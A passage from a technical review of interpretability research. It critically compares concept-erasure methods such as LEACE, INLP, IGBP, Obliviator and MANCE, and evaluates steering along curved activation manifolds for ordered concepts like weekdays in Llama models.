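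Random changes may not be a good guide to the edits researchers make on purpose. Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving towards another natural activation affected the output sooner than moving in a random direction. This would mean networks are most sensitive to changes that carry meaning. But Lee (2024) found that the comparison was flawed because the random directions also depended on the activation being changed. Heimersheim has since become less confident in the result and thinks the random baseline may explain much of the difference.

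Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ran a different test on six models, including Gemma-2-9B. They computed directions for concepts such as wealth and gender from pairs of prompts, as is done for steering vectors. They turned activations towards one concept, another concept, or a mixture of the two, and recorded the angle at which the effect on a late layer passed a threshold.

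They summarised the results with an exponent p. It would be 2 if only the overall size of a change mattered, apart from fixed differences in sensitivity between directions. A higher value means a mixture has to go further than a single concept to have the same effect. They measured about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones.

This supports the idea that networks are more sensitive to meaningful directions, but the difference is small. With an exponent of 2.3, the sine of the angle has to be only about 5 per cent larger for an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions than for either direction alone. Steering vectors point in these more sensitive directions, and because they are meant to change the output, they are often long enough to leave the plateau anyway.

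Edited activations may also lack a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested activations built from the directions of a sparse autoencoder and found that they lacked plateaus like those around natural activations. An edit could therefore give the right output and still leave the network more sensitive to further changes.

Plateaus also do not rule out hidden pathways. These experiments measure the effect on later layers or the output only in the contexts tested, so they can miss a dormant change that has a visible effect only in a different context.

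### Training patches to stay near natural activations

Grant and colleagues try to reduce these risks while the patch is being learned, instead of projecting it afterwards. Their second training goal for DAS, which pulls each patched activation towards an average of suitable natural ones, is the counterfactual latent loss that Grant introduced in 2025. If ĥ is the patched activation and h* is that average, the loss is

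½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss is smallest when ĥ equals h*.

The targets can be hard to obtain. In the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, the task involved continuous quantities, so few activations in the dataset had exactly the right values, and Grant and colleagues had to generate a new text for each patch.

Grant and colleagues also tested whether patches that stay closer to natural activations work better on new data. They used small networks and artificial activations, with classes arranged on a grid. They trained DAS on four closely spaced classes and tested it on four widely spaced ones, then did the reverse. A second version of the loss compared only the parts of the activation that DAS had assigned to the variables. Training with this loss alone gave higher accuracy on the unseen classes than training on outputs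 alone.

Across 30 training runs, a greater Earth Mover's Distance from natural activations was associated with lower accuracy on the unseen classes. Distance explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and an increase of 0.1 corresponded to a fall of about 3.4 percentage points. However, some runs trained on outputs, some on the new loss, and some on both, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between these kinds of training.

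Grant and colleagues say that the loss reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it. The loss can also pull patches towards the wrong point. In the three-unit circuit, the target for class A would be the average of A₁ and A₂, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the circuit does not recognise as class A. Separate targets for A₁ and A₂ would solve the problem, but the researcher would first have to discover that class A comes in two forms.

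## Does constrained concept erasure preserve other concepts better?

MANCE, the erasure method based on the manifold constraint hypothesis, usually removes more of the target concept than older methods for the same measured damage to other concepts. This is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the unconstrained version that Avitan and colleagues compared with MANCE also takes steps of a different size. They measured the results with small probes and never ran a model on the edited activations.

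### Older erasure methods

*Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). INLP trains a linear probe to predict the concept, then removes the direction the probe uses. If w is this direction, scaled to length 1, each activation x becomes x − (w·x)w. A new probe may still predict the concept from another direction, so INLP repeats the process. Each round removes one dimension, along with anything else the model encoded there.

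LEACE needs only one step (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023, *LEACE*). For a concept with two values, it gives the examples of each value the same average activation while changing the activations as little as possible. A linear probe trained in the usual way then can't use the activations to predict the concept.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might still detect the erased concept. Suppose the activations for women's biographies lie on a circle of radius 1, and those for men's on a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. The two averages are equal, but the distance from the centre always reveals the gender.

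Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) uses nonlinear probes to find such patterns (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023, *Shielded Representations*). Let f(x) be the probe's output, which is positive for one group and negative for the other. IGBP replaces x with

x − f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²

where ∇f(x) is the gradient. If f is linear, this puts x exactly on the boundary where the probe cannot decide. If f is curved, x lands near the boundary, and IGBP trains a new probe and repeats.

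*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that directly targets statistical dependence on the unwanted concept. Its measure of dependence, with a suitable choice of functions, is zero only when two variables are independent. In each round, Obliviator trains an encoder whose output depends as little as possible on the unwanted concept but still depends on the original activation. It then keeps features of that output that preserve the wanted information and are uncorrelated with the unwanted concept. It can also use labels for a concept worth protecting, if available.

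Akbari and colleagues found that erasure harms other concepts more in some models than in others. With profession labels, they erased gender from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. The loss was greater in BERT, an older and smaller model. They conclude that the loss reflects how each model entangles the two concepts, and not necessarily a real-world link between them.

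### How MANCE edits an activation

MANCE runs for 60 rounds. In each round, it edits every activation x in four steps:

1. Find the gradient of a nonlinear probe at x, which is the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. MANCE trains a new probe every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal can expose others.
2. Estimate the tangent space from the natural activations nearest to x, and project the gradient onto it. The neighbours always come from the original, unedited activations.
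3. Multiply each tangent component of the gradient by the neighbours' spread in that direction, then scale the result to length 1. Call this direction û.
4. Move x along û by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

The weighting in step 3 can change the edit's direction a lot. Suppose the gradient has components of 0.6 and 0.8 along two tangent directions, and the neighbours spread ten times as far along the first. After weighting and rescaling, the components are 0.99 and 0.13, so the edit goes almost entirely along the first direction, although the gradient pointed more towards the second.

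Avitan and colleagues write that the edit weakens automatically when little of the gradient lies in the tangent space, but rescaling the projected gradient to length 1 cancels this effect. Even if only 1 per cent of the gradient remains after projection, the step can still be as long as the limit allows.

The update itself has the form

x − λ(x·û)û

A step with λ = 1 would remove the component of x along û. MANCE makes λ as large as the distance limit allows, up to 64. The average in the text experiments was 29.31. If the component is 0.5 and the limit is 10, λ is 20 and the component becomes −9.5. Most steps therefore reverse the component's sign and increase its magnitude, although Avitan and colleagues describe the aim as reducing the component.

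They also test two variants. MANCE+ applies LEACE before the 60 rounds. MANCE++ applies LEACE and then CovMatch, which removes the two directions along which the two groups' variances differ most. In the example with two circles, the men's variance is four times the women's in every direction, so CovMatch would remove the whole plane.

### The experiments

For text, Avitan and colleagues took activations from the middle layer of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts from each, which makes 39 settings:

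- **Gender** in biographies, with profession as the control concept.
- **Safety** of a model's response, with helpfulness as the control.
- **Sycophancy**, with the preferred answer as the control.

Each setting had 2,400 test examples.

For images, they used CLIP's activations on photographs of celebrities. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with text. They erased each of 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing lipstick, and measured the damage as the average loss of accuracy on five other attributes. They did this once with the five attributes most correlated with the erased one and once with the five least correlated, giving 80 settings, each with 1,200 training images and 300 test images.

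A method covers a setting if at least one of its rounds stays within the damage limit. Its leakage in that setting is the lowest leakage among those rounds. Avitan and colleagues consider a concept erased to chance if the probe's accuracy is within half a percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the more common answer.

### Results for text

The table shows the text results at damage limits of 1 and 5 percentage points. AmbCE++ is the unconstrained version of MANCE++. Each method's leakage is an average over only the settings it covers.

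| Method | Leakage (limit 1) | Covered | At chance | Leakage (limit 5) | Covered | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 5 | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 7 | 13.7 | 39 | 8 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 37 | 4 | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 13 | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| LEACE + CovMatch | 9.6 | 30 | 12 | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
| AmbCE++ | 5.7 | 20 | 7 | 10.0 | 32 | 11 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 35 | 13 | 1.8 | 39 | 24 |
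| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 38 | 23 | 0.7 | 39 | 29 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 19 | 0.0 | 38 | 34 |

MANCE++ is clearly the most effective method with a limit of 5 points. With a limit of 1 point, MANCE+ leaves slightly less leakage and covers five more settings than MANCE++. Plain MANCE does a little worse at that limit than Obliviator, which has no manifold constraint.

The averages can mislead because they cover different settings. AmbCE++'s average leakage rises from 5.7 to 10.0 when the limit is looser, probably because the average then includes harder settings. Avitan and colleagues also report Obliviator's coverage at the 1-point limit as 13 settings in one table and 39 in another. The larger figure fits their detailed results, which include settings where Obliviator stays within the limit but still has high leakage, such as 24.6 points for gender in Mistral 7B.

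MANCE++ has its largest advantage on gender. With a limit of 5 points, it erased gender to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. With a limit of 1 point, MANCE++ did so in only three. At that limit, it left 21.5 points of leakage in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while IGBP left 4.1.

Avitan and colleagues also applied MANCE after the older methods. With a limit of 1 point, this reduced average leakage from 19.1 to 1.5 points for LEACE, from 15.2 to 1.8 for INLP and from 11.5 to 1.6 for IGBP. MANCE is clearly a useful addition, but LEACE and INLP cannot target nonlinear signals, so adding another nonlinear method might also have reduced their leakage. Avitan and colleagues did not test 60 unconstrained rounds after the older methods for comparison.

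MANCE is also slower. It took about eight minutes to erase gender from Qwen2.5-1.5B on one GPU, compared with 24 seconds for Obliviator and 4 seconds for LEACE.

### Results for images

The image settings with strongly correlated controls are the harder test of whether an edit spares other concepts. The table shows how many of the 40 attributes each method covered and how many it erased to chance.

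| Method | Covered (limit 1) | At chance | Covered (limit 5) | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 20 | 11 | 40 | 16 |
| INLP | 40 | 26 | 40 | 26 |
| IGBP | 40 | 13 | 40 | 13 |
| Obliviator | 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| AmbCE++ | 3 | 1 | 33 | 17 |
| MANCE | 40 | 23 | 40 | 31 |
| MANCE+ | 22 | 17 | 40 | 31 |
| MANCE++ | 19 | 15 | 38 | 33 |

With a limit of 1 point, MANCE++ covers 19 attributes and Obliviator covers 2. But INLP, the oldest and one of the simplest methods, covers all 40 and erases 26 to chance, compared with 15 for MANCE++. Some of these successes mean little because there is hardly any leakage to remove. For example, few of the people in the photographs are bald, so a probe that always predicts "not bald" is nearly always right.

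Plain MANCE covers all 40 attributes, but adding LEACE reduces this to 22, and adding CovMatch reduces it to 19. The unconstrained projections seem to cause damage that the constrained rounds avoid, as the hypothesis predicts. However, coverage favours methods that take small steps. The first round of MANCE hardly changes anything, so it can stay within the limit even if later rounds do not, whereas LEACE has to make its whole edit at once.

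Common attributes show more clearly what the constraint protects. MANCE++ erased the attribute of being male to chance with less than 1 point of damage to weakly correlated controls. When the controls were strongly correlated with being male, it left 37.3 points of leakage even with up to 5 points of damage allowed, exactly as much as LEACE. Avitan and colleagues use the controls only to measure damage, so the edit that erased the attribute to chance must also have damaged strongly correlated attributes, such as wearing lipstick, by more than 5 points on average.

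Some of this loss is probably unavoidable, since lipstick is a strong clue to gender in these photographs. But staying near the manifold did not protect the concepts most at risk. An unconstrained method, IGBP, did better for some attributes. With strongly correlated controls and a limit of 5 points, it left 1.0 point of leakage for attractiveness, while MANCE++ left 15.3.

### The unconstrained version takes different steps

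AmbCE++ is the most direct test of the hypothesis. It starts with the same two projections as MANCE++ and trains the same kind of probe, but it follows the full gradient rather than only the part in the tangent space. Avitan and colleagues conclude from its poor results that the gains of MANCE++ come from the manifold constraint.

But AmbCE++ also drops the weighting and the distance limit for each activation. It uses λ = 29.31, the average value in MANCE++, for every activation. Avitan and colleagues treat this as matching the size of the steps, but it does not match the distance moved, at least if AmbCE++ uses the same update formula.

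If MANCE would move two activations by a distance of 1 each, and their components along û are 0.02 and 0.1, their λ values are 50 and 10, which average 30. Using 30 for both would move the first by 0.6 and the second by 3, an average of 1.8. When the distance limits are equal, a shared average λ always makes the average step longer, unless all the components have the same size.

Repeated steps could make this much worse. With λ = 29.31, each step multiplies the component by −28.31. If the gradient kept the same direction for three rounds, a component of 0.02 would become −0.57, then 16, then −454. The direction will change somewhat as the activation moves, but AmbCE++ has no distance limit to stop such growth. In MANCE, by contrast, λ shrinks when the component is large.

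The results suggest that the steps were too large. LEACE and CovMatch alone stay within the 1-point limit in 30 text settings, but AmbCE++, which starts from their output, does so in only 20, so its first step must have broken the limit in at least ten settings. For gender in Llama 3.2 3B, the best AmbCE++ edit within 3 points of damage left 30.3 points of leakage, more than the 25.5 left by LEACE and CovMatch before AmbCE++ started.

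IGBP, which has no manifold constraint, left only 2.1 points in the same setting, and MANCE++ left none. AmbCE++ therefore poorly represents unconstrained editing. Its failure shows that one unconstrained method works badly, which could be because of the direction of its steps, their length or both.

### Did the constraint keep edits near the manifold?

Avitan and colleagues do not report how far the edited activations are from natural ones for either MANCE++ or AmbCE++, so it is unclear whether the constraint kept the edits on the manifold or only closer to it than the unconstrained steps did.

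The distance limit applies only to each round, so sixty steps, each a tenth of the average neighbour distance, could move an activation about six times that distance if they all went in the same direction. Even if the activation stayed on the manifold, it could end up among the activations for very different texts. Tangent steps also do not return an activation to the manifold once it has drifted off, and MANCE+ and MANCE++ begin with projections that may already have moved the activations off it.

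It is also unclear how much the constraint restricts the edit. If the tangent space for biographies has about 400 dimensions, as estimates of intrinsic dimension suggest, it spans almost half of the smallest model's 896 dimensions and about 7 per cent of the largest model's 5,376. Avitan and colleagues did not test other numbers of directions or state how many neighbours they used. They also did not test the projection without the weighting, and the weighting may explain much of the benefit.

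The pattern across concepts does not fit the hypothesis very well either. The constraint should help most where the intrinsic dimension is low, so it should help more with sycophancy than with gender. But LEACE and CovMatch had already reduced the sycophancy probe's average accuracy to 56.3 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent for guessing the more common answer, so the constrained rounds had almost nothing left to remove.

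For gender and safety, they left 14.8 and 11.5 points of leakage, so these 26 settings provide nearly all the evidence from text. The safety settings may be weak evidence about whether erasure preserves other concepts. With a limit of 5 points, the best edit by MANCE++ changed accuracy on helpfulness by 0.0 points in ten of the 13 models, though a difference of three test examples would have shown up as 0.1. Perhaps the helpfulness probe gave every example the same answer, both before and after the edit, and so could not have detected any damage. This is hard to check because the tables give only the change in accuracy on control concepts.

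### How reliable are the probes?

The probe that measures leakage has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, whereas the probes that guide MANCE have 512 hidden units and train for 800 steps. If this smaller probe fails to detect the concept, the concept may be gone, or the probe may be too weak.

The probe can miss information that is still in the activations. After LEACE, it predicted gender from the activations of Gemma-3-12B no better than always guessing the more common answer, which is right 53.9 per cent of the time. After CovMatch removed two more directions, the probe's accuracy rose to 60.6 per cent. A projection cannot add information about gender, so the information must already have been there after LEACE.

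Avitan and colleagues also choose the best round using the same test examples they use to report its score. An accuracy near 54 per cent has a standard error of about 1 point with 2,400 examples, and almost 3 points with 300 images. The best of 60 rounds may therefore look better partly by luck, while LEACE is applied only once. This matters less for the comparison with AmbCE++, which also edits over many rounds.

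A stricter test would train larger probes several times and report the highest accuracy, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) do in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They use probes with five hidden layers and train each leakage probe three times. They warn that weaker probes make erasure look more complete than it is.

### Protecting unlabelled concepts without a manifold

Simai and colleagues also offer a different way to protect unlabelled concepts. They train an encoder to compress each activation into a code that is independent of gender. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the original activation from the code and the gender label. Since the label supplies the gender, the code has to contain everything else needed for the reconstruction.

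They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of gender, no other gender-independent code can retain more information about the activation. The proof assumes that the rest of the activation's content is independent of gender, but professions are not. In a simulation, as this dependence increased, the code still hid the concept but lost more of the information that overlapped with it, while keeping nearly all the rest.

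On BERT's activations for biographies, Simai and colleagues' method reduced gender accuracy to about 56 per cent, close to guessing, and kept profession accuracy at about 74 per cent. At a similar level of erasure, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 61 per cent with profession labels and 56 per cent without them. Simai and colleagues did not test MANCE, so it is unclear whether their method or MANCE is better. But their method improved a lot on Obliviator without a manifold constraint, so beating Obliviator is not in itself evidence for one.

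### Probes cannot replace running the model

The same paper shows how misleading probes can be for evaluating an edit. Simai and colleagues trained their method on last-layer activations from Qwen2.5-7B, with toxicity as the concept. They then replaced each activation with the decoder's output for "non-toxic" and generated text with the model.

This edit scored well on probes trained on the original activations. A toxicity probe classified 93 per cent of the edited toxic activations as non-toxic. A topic probe's accuracy fell from 52 per cent before the edit to 45 per cent after it. On both measures, the edit looked about as good as, or better than, a simpler method that matches the averages and covariances of the two groups.

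But the text was unusable. Its perplexity, or how unlikely the unedited model finds it, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Reconstructing the activations without changing the toxicity label had a similar effect, although the topic probe's accuracy fell by only about 3 points. The damage therefore came from reconstruction errors that hardly affected the probes. When Simai and colleagues kept the original activation and added only the difference between the decoder's outputs for the two labels, perplexity was 3.81.

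MANCE makes a different kind of edit and may do much less harm. Its output has the same number of dimensions as the original activation, so researchers could test this by putting the output back into the model. Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions, in which case it would need to be converted first. Until someone runs this test on MANCE, its results measure only how well probes can read the edited activations, not whether the model can still use them.

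### An experiment that would isolate the constraint

A fair test would change only the direction of the steps. All versions would start from the original activations, without LEACE or CovMatch, and train new probes on the same schedule. In each round, every activation would move by the same distance in every version. The researchers would then compare at least four ways of choosing the direction:

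- the full gradient
- the gradient projected onto the local tangent space
- the gradient projected onto a random subspace with the same number of dimensions
- the gradient projected onto the directions in which the whole dataset varies most, again with the same number of dimensions

If the tangent space did no better than the random subspace, the benefit would come only from restricting the edit to fewer directions. If the tangent space did no better than the directions of greatest overall variation, researchers would not need a local estimate of the manifold. Running each projection with and without weighting by spread would show how much the weighting contributes.

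Researchers should compare edits that leave the same leakage, choosing the edits on validation data and checking the leakage with strong probes. They should then measure the damage to many control concepts, including some closely correlated with the target, and the distance from the edited activations to natural activations that the method had not used as neighbours. They should also put the edited activations back into the model and measure how much its output changes. The hypothesis would gain support if the tangent edits stayed closer to natural activations, damaged the control concepts less, and disturbed the model's output less than the other edits did.

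## Does steering along a curved manifold produce more natural outputs?

For simple, ordered concepts such as the days of the week, steering along a curve fitted to natural activations usually gives more natural intermediate outputs than steering in a straight line. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the curve. In the main language-model experiments, the two methods changed different parts of the activation, and a later paper that removed this difference found almost no gap between them. Both paths also end at the same point, so the curve affects only the states in between.

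### A shortcut through the week

Suppose the seven weekday clusters in Llama 3.1 8B were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days would be 51 degrees apart, and Monday and Thursday 154 degrees apart. The straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 1.95 long, and its midpoint would be only 0.22 from the centre. The arc from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday would be 2.69 long.

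The midpoint of the line is 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and 1.22 from Saturday, the furthest day. No day is close to the midpoint, so the network's answer there is hard to predict.

A curved route matters less over short distances. The arc from Monday to Thursday is 38 per cent longer than the straight line, but the arc from Monday to Tuesday is only 3 per cent longer. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers language models between personas, uses the ratio of arc length to straight-line length to predict when a curved route will help. When the ratio for two personas is close to 1, the two routes nearly coincide.

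### One curve for activations, another for outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They edited the last token's activation in layer 28, a few layers before the output.

They fitted the activation curve in three steps:

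1. Reduce the activations to the 64 directions in which they vary most.
2. Average the activations for all questions with the same answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday.
3. Draw a cubic spline through the averages, closing it into a loop for weekdays and months.

They fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold, to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output consists of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The probabilities add up to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The Hellinger distance between two outputs p and q is the straight-line distance between their points, divided by √2:

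d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖/√2

The distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no token in common. Wurgaft and colleagues again averaged the outputs for each answer and drew a spline through the averages. The weekday outputs also form a loop, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to its answer.

To steer from one value to another, they moved the activation from one average, h₀, to another, h₁. The straight route is

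(1 − t)h₀ + th₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. The curved route is

s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where s is the spline, and u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two averages along it. They inserted 50 points from each route into the network and recorded the outputs for 16 different prompts.

They then measured how far each output q was from the nearest output p on the behaviour manifold, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

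−ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The energy of the route is the sum of this distance over the 50 points. A low energy means the outputs stayed close to the fitted curve.

### Results in Llama 3.1 8B

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along straight lines, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire also shows a case where tokens other than days of the week became the model's main prediction partway along the straight line.

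The table gives the energy of each route. It also shows how well distances along the behaviour manifold correlate with distances between activations, measured either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

| Task | Energy, curve | Energy, line | Correlation, curve | Correlation, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
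| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The line's energy is between 2.6 and 3.0 times that of the curve. If an output's only fault is that a share m of the probability has gone to tokens that natural outputs never use, its distance is −½ ln(1 − m). If the energy is spread evenly over 50 points, the weekday energies correspond to 1.4 per cent of misplaced probability for the curve and 3.7 per cent for the line. For ages, the figures are 19 and 42 per cent. The line's errors are probably concentrated near the middle of the route, so its worst outputs will be much less natural than these averages suggest.

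Wurgaft and colleagues interpret the correlations as evidence that activations and outputs share the same geometry, but high correlations would be likely even without a shared geometry. Suppose the average activations for different letters were all equally far apart, and so were the average outputs. A curve through either set in alphabetical order would cover about the same distance from each letter to the next, so distances along both curves would grow with the number of letters in between and correlate almost perfectly. Straight-line distances would all be equal, so they could not correlate with anything. The weekday result is more informative because the order came from the activations themselves, whereas the researchers supplied the order for letters and ages.

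Some of the difference in energy between steering along the line and along the curve may come from how much of the activation each method replaced. Steering along the line replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while steering along the curve replaced only the part in the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest from the original prompt.

### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 outputs along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would produce them, starting from a straight line between two averages. The search objective did not use the activation curve.

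They used a version of R² to measure how closely the resulting path followed the curve, where a value of 1 means the path lies exactly on it.

| Task | Path found by the search | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

In every task, the search bent the line towards the activation curve. This is some of the better evidence that the curve matters to the network, since the researchers gave the search only target outputs.

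But the search could change activations along only 32 of the 64 directions used to fit the curve, so it could not find paths that leave the region of natural activations in any of the thousands of other directions. The R² also doesn't measure departures from the curve in directions where the curve itself hardly varies. For months, letters and ages, a small penalty also discouraged activations of unusual length.

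Even within this space, many paths could produce nearly the same outputs. The search could adjust 32 numbers at each point, but the eight weekday probabilities contain only seven independent numbers because they add up to 1. The experiment shows that one of these paths lies fairly close to the curve, but others might not.

### A grid of words and a car in a valley

A curve through the weekdays has only one coordinate, so Wurgaft and colleagues also tested manifolds with two coordinates. They used a task by Park and colleagues that places unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", on a five-by-five grid. The input is a walk of 2,048 words in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. From this text alone, the model learns to predict which words can come next, and its activations take on the shape of the grid.

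Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved sheet to these activations. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the model's predictions up or down the grid with little sideways movement, and steering along the other moved them sideways. Steering along straight lines again made the predictions jump. A nine-by-nine cylinder gave similar results. The grid experiment comes closer to testing surgicality than the weekday experiment, since the edit should change one coordinate and preserve the other. It also shows that a model can form such shapes within a single prompt, without having seen the grid in training.

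The video experiment again used the simulated car in a valley, where a network's activations for different car positions form a curve. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along this curve, the car in the predicted images moved smoothly up the hill. Moving the activation in a straight line instead made the car blur or appear in an ambiguous place, then jump to its destination.

The images are good evidence for the curve, but the numerical results are much weaker evidence. The network does not output probabilities for the car's position, so Wurgaft and colleagues calculated them from the distances between an activation and points on the activation curve. This makes the "behaviour manifold" in this experiment another form of the activation curve. It is therefore unsurprising that distances along the two curves correlate at 0.996, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances, and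 that the reverse search returned to the activation curve.

### Three ways to measure a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe these methods as different choices of geometry. A geometry assigns a length to every path, and the shortest path between two points is its geodesic. If π(t) is the activation at time t and π′(t) is its velocity, the length is

∫ √(π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t)) dt

where the matrix G says how much movement costs at each point and in each direction. They consider three versions of G:

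- **Flat:** G = I, the identity matrix. Movement costs the same everywhere, so geodesics are straight lines.
- **Density:** G(h) = I/(αρ(h) + β), where ρ(h) is proportional to the density of natural activations near h. Movement is cheap where natural activations are common.
- **Pullback:** G(h) = J(h)ᵀgJ(h) + εI, where J(h) describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation, and g measures distance between outputs. Movement costs more if it changes the output more.

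Under the density geometry, whether the curved route is shorter depends on the constants α and β. Suppose α = 1 and the density is 1 on the weekday circle and 0 elsewhere. If β = 0.01, the arc from Monday to Thursday has a length of about 2.7, while the straight line has a length of about 19.5. If β = 2, the line is shorter, with a length of 1.38 compared with 1.55 for the arc. The experiments follow the spline directly, so they don't require a choice of α and β.

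The pullback geometry doesn't automatically favour the curve either. If the model were certain of its answers, the outputs for different days would be at right angles on the sphere. The shortest route from Monday to Thursday would be a quarter circle, along which probability moves directly from one day to the other. A route through Tuesday and Wednesday would be three times as long, and would be the shortest only if the outputs had to stay on the behaviour manifold.

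In the video experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues used the shortest unrestricted route between two outputs as the target, and the matching path through the activations left the activation curve. The activation and output geometries therefore agree partly because both follow curves fitted through the same ordered values.

### Learning the geometry without labels

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* tries to learn the pullback geometry instead of fitting a spline. In its most successful version, an encoder learns to compress activations so that the distances between them match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. The researcher must list the relevant tokens, such as the seven days of the week, but doesn't need to label each prompt or specify the order of the days. The method then searches for the shortest path under the learned geometry.

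The paper tested this method on the same four tasks. It also repeated the comparison between lines and splines, this time with both methods changing the same 64 directions. The energies are on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues, so they can be compared only within the table. The last two columns give the probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

| Task | Energy, line | Energy, spline | Energy, learned path | Target, line or spline | Target, learned path |
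|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 4.9% | 20.2% |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 12.8% | 46.7% |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 13.8% | 78.5% |

The spline was barely better than the line for weekdays and slightly worse for months and ages. This is only weak evidence against curved steering, because neither path steered the model well. For weekdays, the target day was the most likely token at the end of only 29 per cent of the paths. Along the spline, the most likely token was a weekday at only about 5 per cent of the points. When an edit has this little control over the answer, the shape of its path can't matter much. It is unclear why the same kind of edit worked so much better for Wurgaft and colleagues.

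The learned path had much lower energy for weekdays and months, but it also replaced all 4,096 numbers. Encoders restricted to the 64 directions did no better than the line in any of the 22 versions tested. The size of the edit may therefore explain much of the improvement.

The paper also reports paths computed from the exact pullback geometry for weekdays, which differed from the learned ones by only 0.2 per cent of the distance between the endpoints. It presents this as evidence that the encoder learned the right geometry. However, both searches started from the straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, so their paths would also agree if neither search had moved far from that line. Comparing the learned path with steering along the straight line, and along a spline fitted in the full space, would help check this, but the paper leaves that for future work.

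For letters and ages, the learned path was less natural than the line. The choice of Hellinger distance may be the reason. If the model is fairly sure of its answers, its outputs for age 20 share almost no tokens with its outputs for 40 or 80. Both distances are then close to 1, so they do little to make the encoder place 40 between 20 and 80. This would explain why the learned path passed through only 14 per cent of the ages between its endpoints, compared with 95 per cent for the spline.

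### Steering a belief about an average

When Sarfati and colleagues moved Llama 3.2 1B's predicted mean from 300 to 500, only the curved route kept the spread close to its original value of 100, as the first section described.

They also steered with probes, each trained to recognise activations for one mean. Adding the difference between the probe directions for 700 and 300 again distorted the spread. Changing the direction gradually, by interpolating between the probes for intermediate means, kept the spread roughly constant from 300 to about 500 but not beyond.

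However, a wide spread can be natural. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then numbers with a mean of 700. The predicted mean soon moved to 700, but the spread first widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. Ordinary text can therefore lead the model through states where it predicts a wide range of numbers. The straight line clearly leaves the concept manifold for a spread of 100, but this experiment does not show whether it also leaves the activation manifold of the whole layer.

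Researchers also cannot always build a manifold from separate curves. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for changes in the mean and another for changes in the spread, then added the two changes to predict activations for new combinations of mean and spread. The predictions did not match the real activations. To steer both properties at once, they would have to fit a surface to many such combinations, which takes much more data than fitting two curves.

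### What does the curve add?

Both routes from Monday to Thursday start at Monday's average activation and end at Thursday's. A researcher who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" can insert Thursday's average without following either route.

The route matters for partial changes, such as moving a predicted mean from 300 to 500. But fitting the spline already requires average activations for values in between. Sarfati and colleagues had activations for means at intervals of 50, including 500, so they could have inserted the average for 500 and got much the same result. The spline is useful mainly for values missing from the data, such as 525. A good test would be to fit the curve without several neighbouring values and check whether it still produces the right outputs in the gap.

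The energy measure also has limits. It uses the distance to the nearest point on the behaviour manifold, so an edit meant to move the output from Monday to Thursday would have an energy close to zero if the output stayed at Monday throughout.

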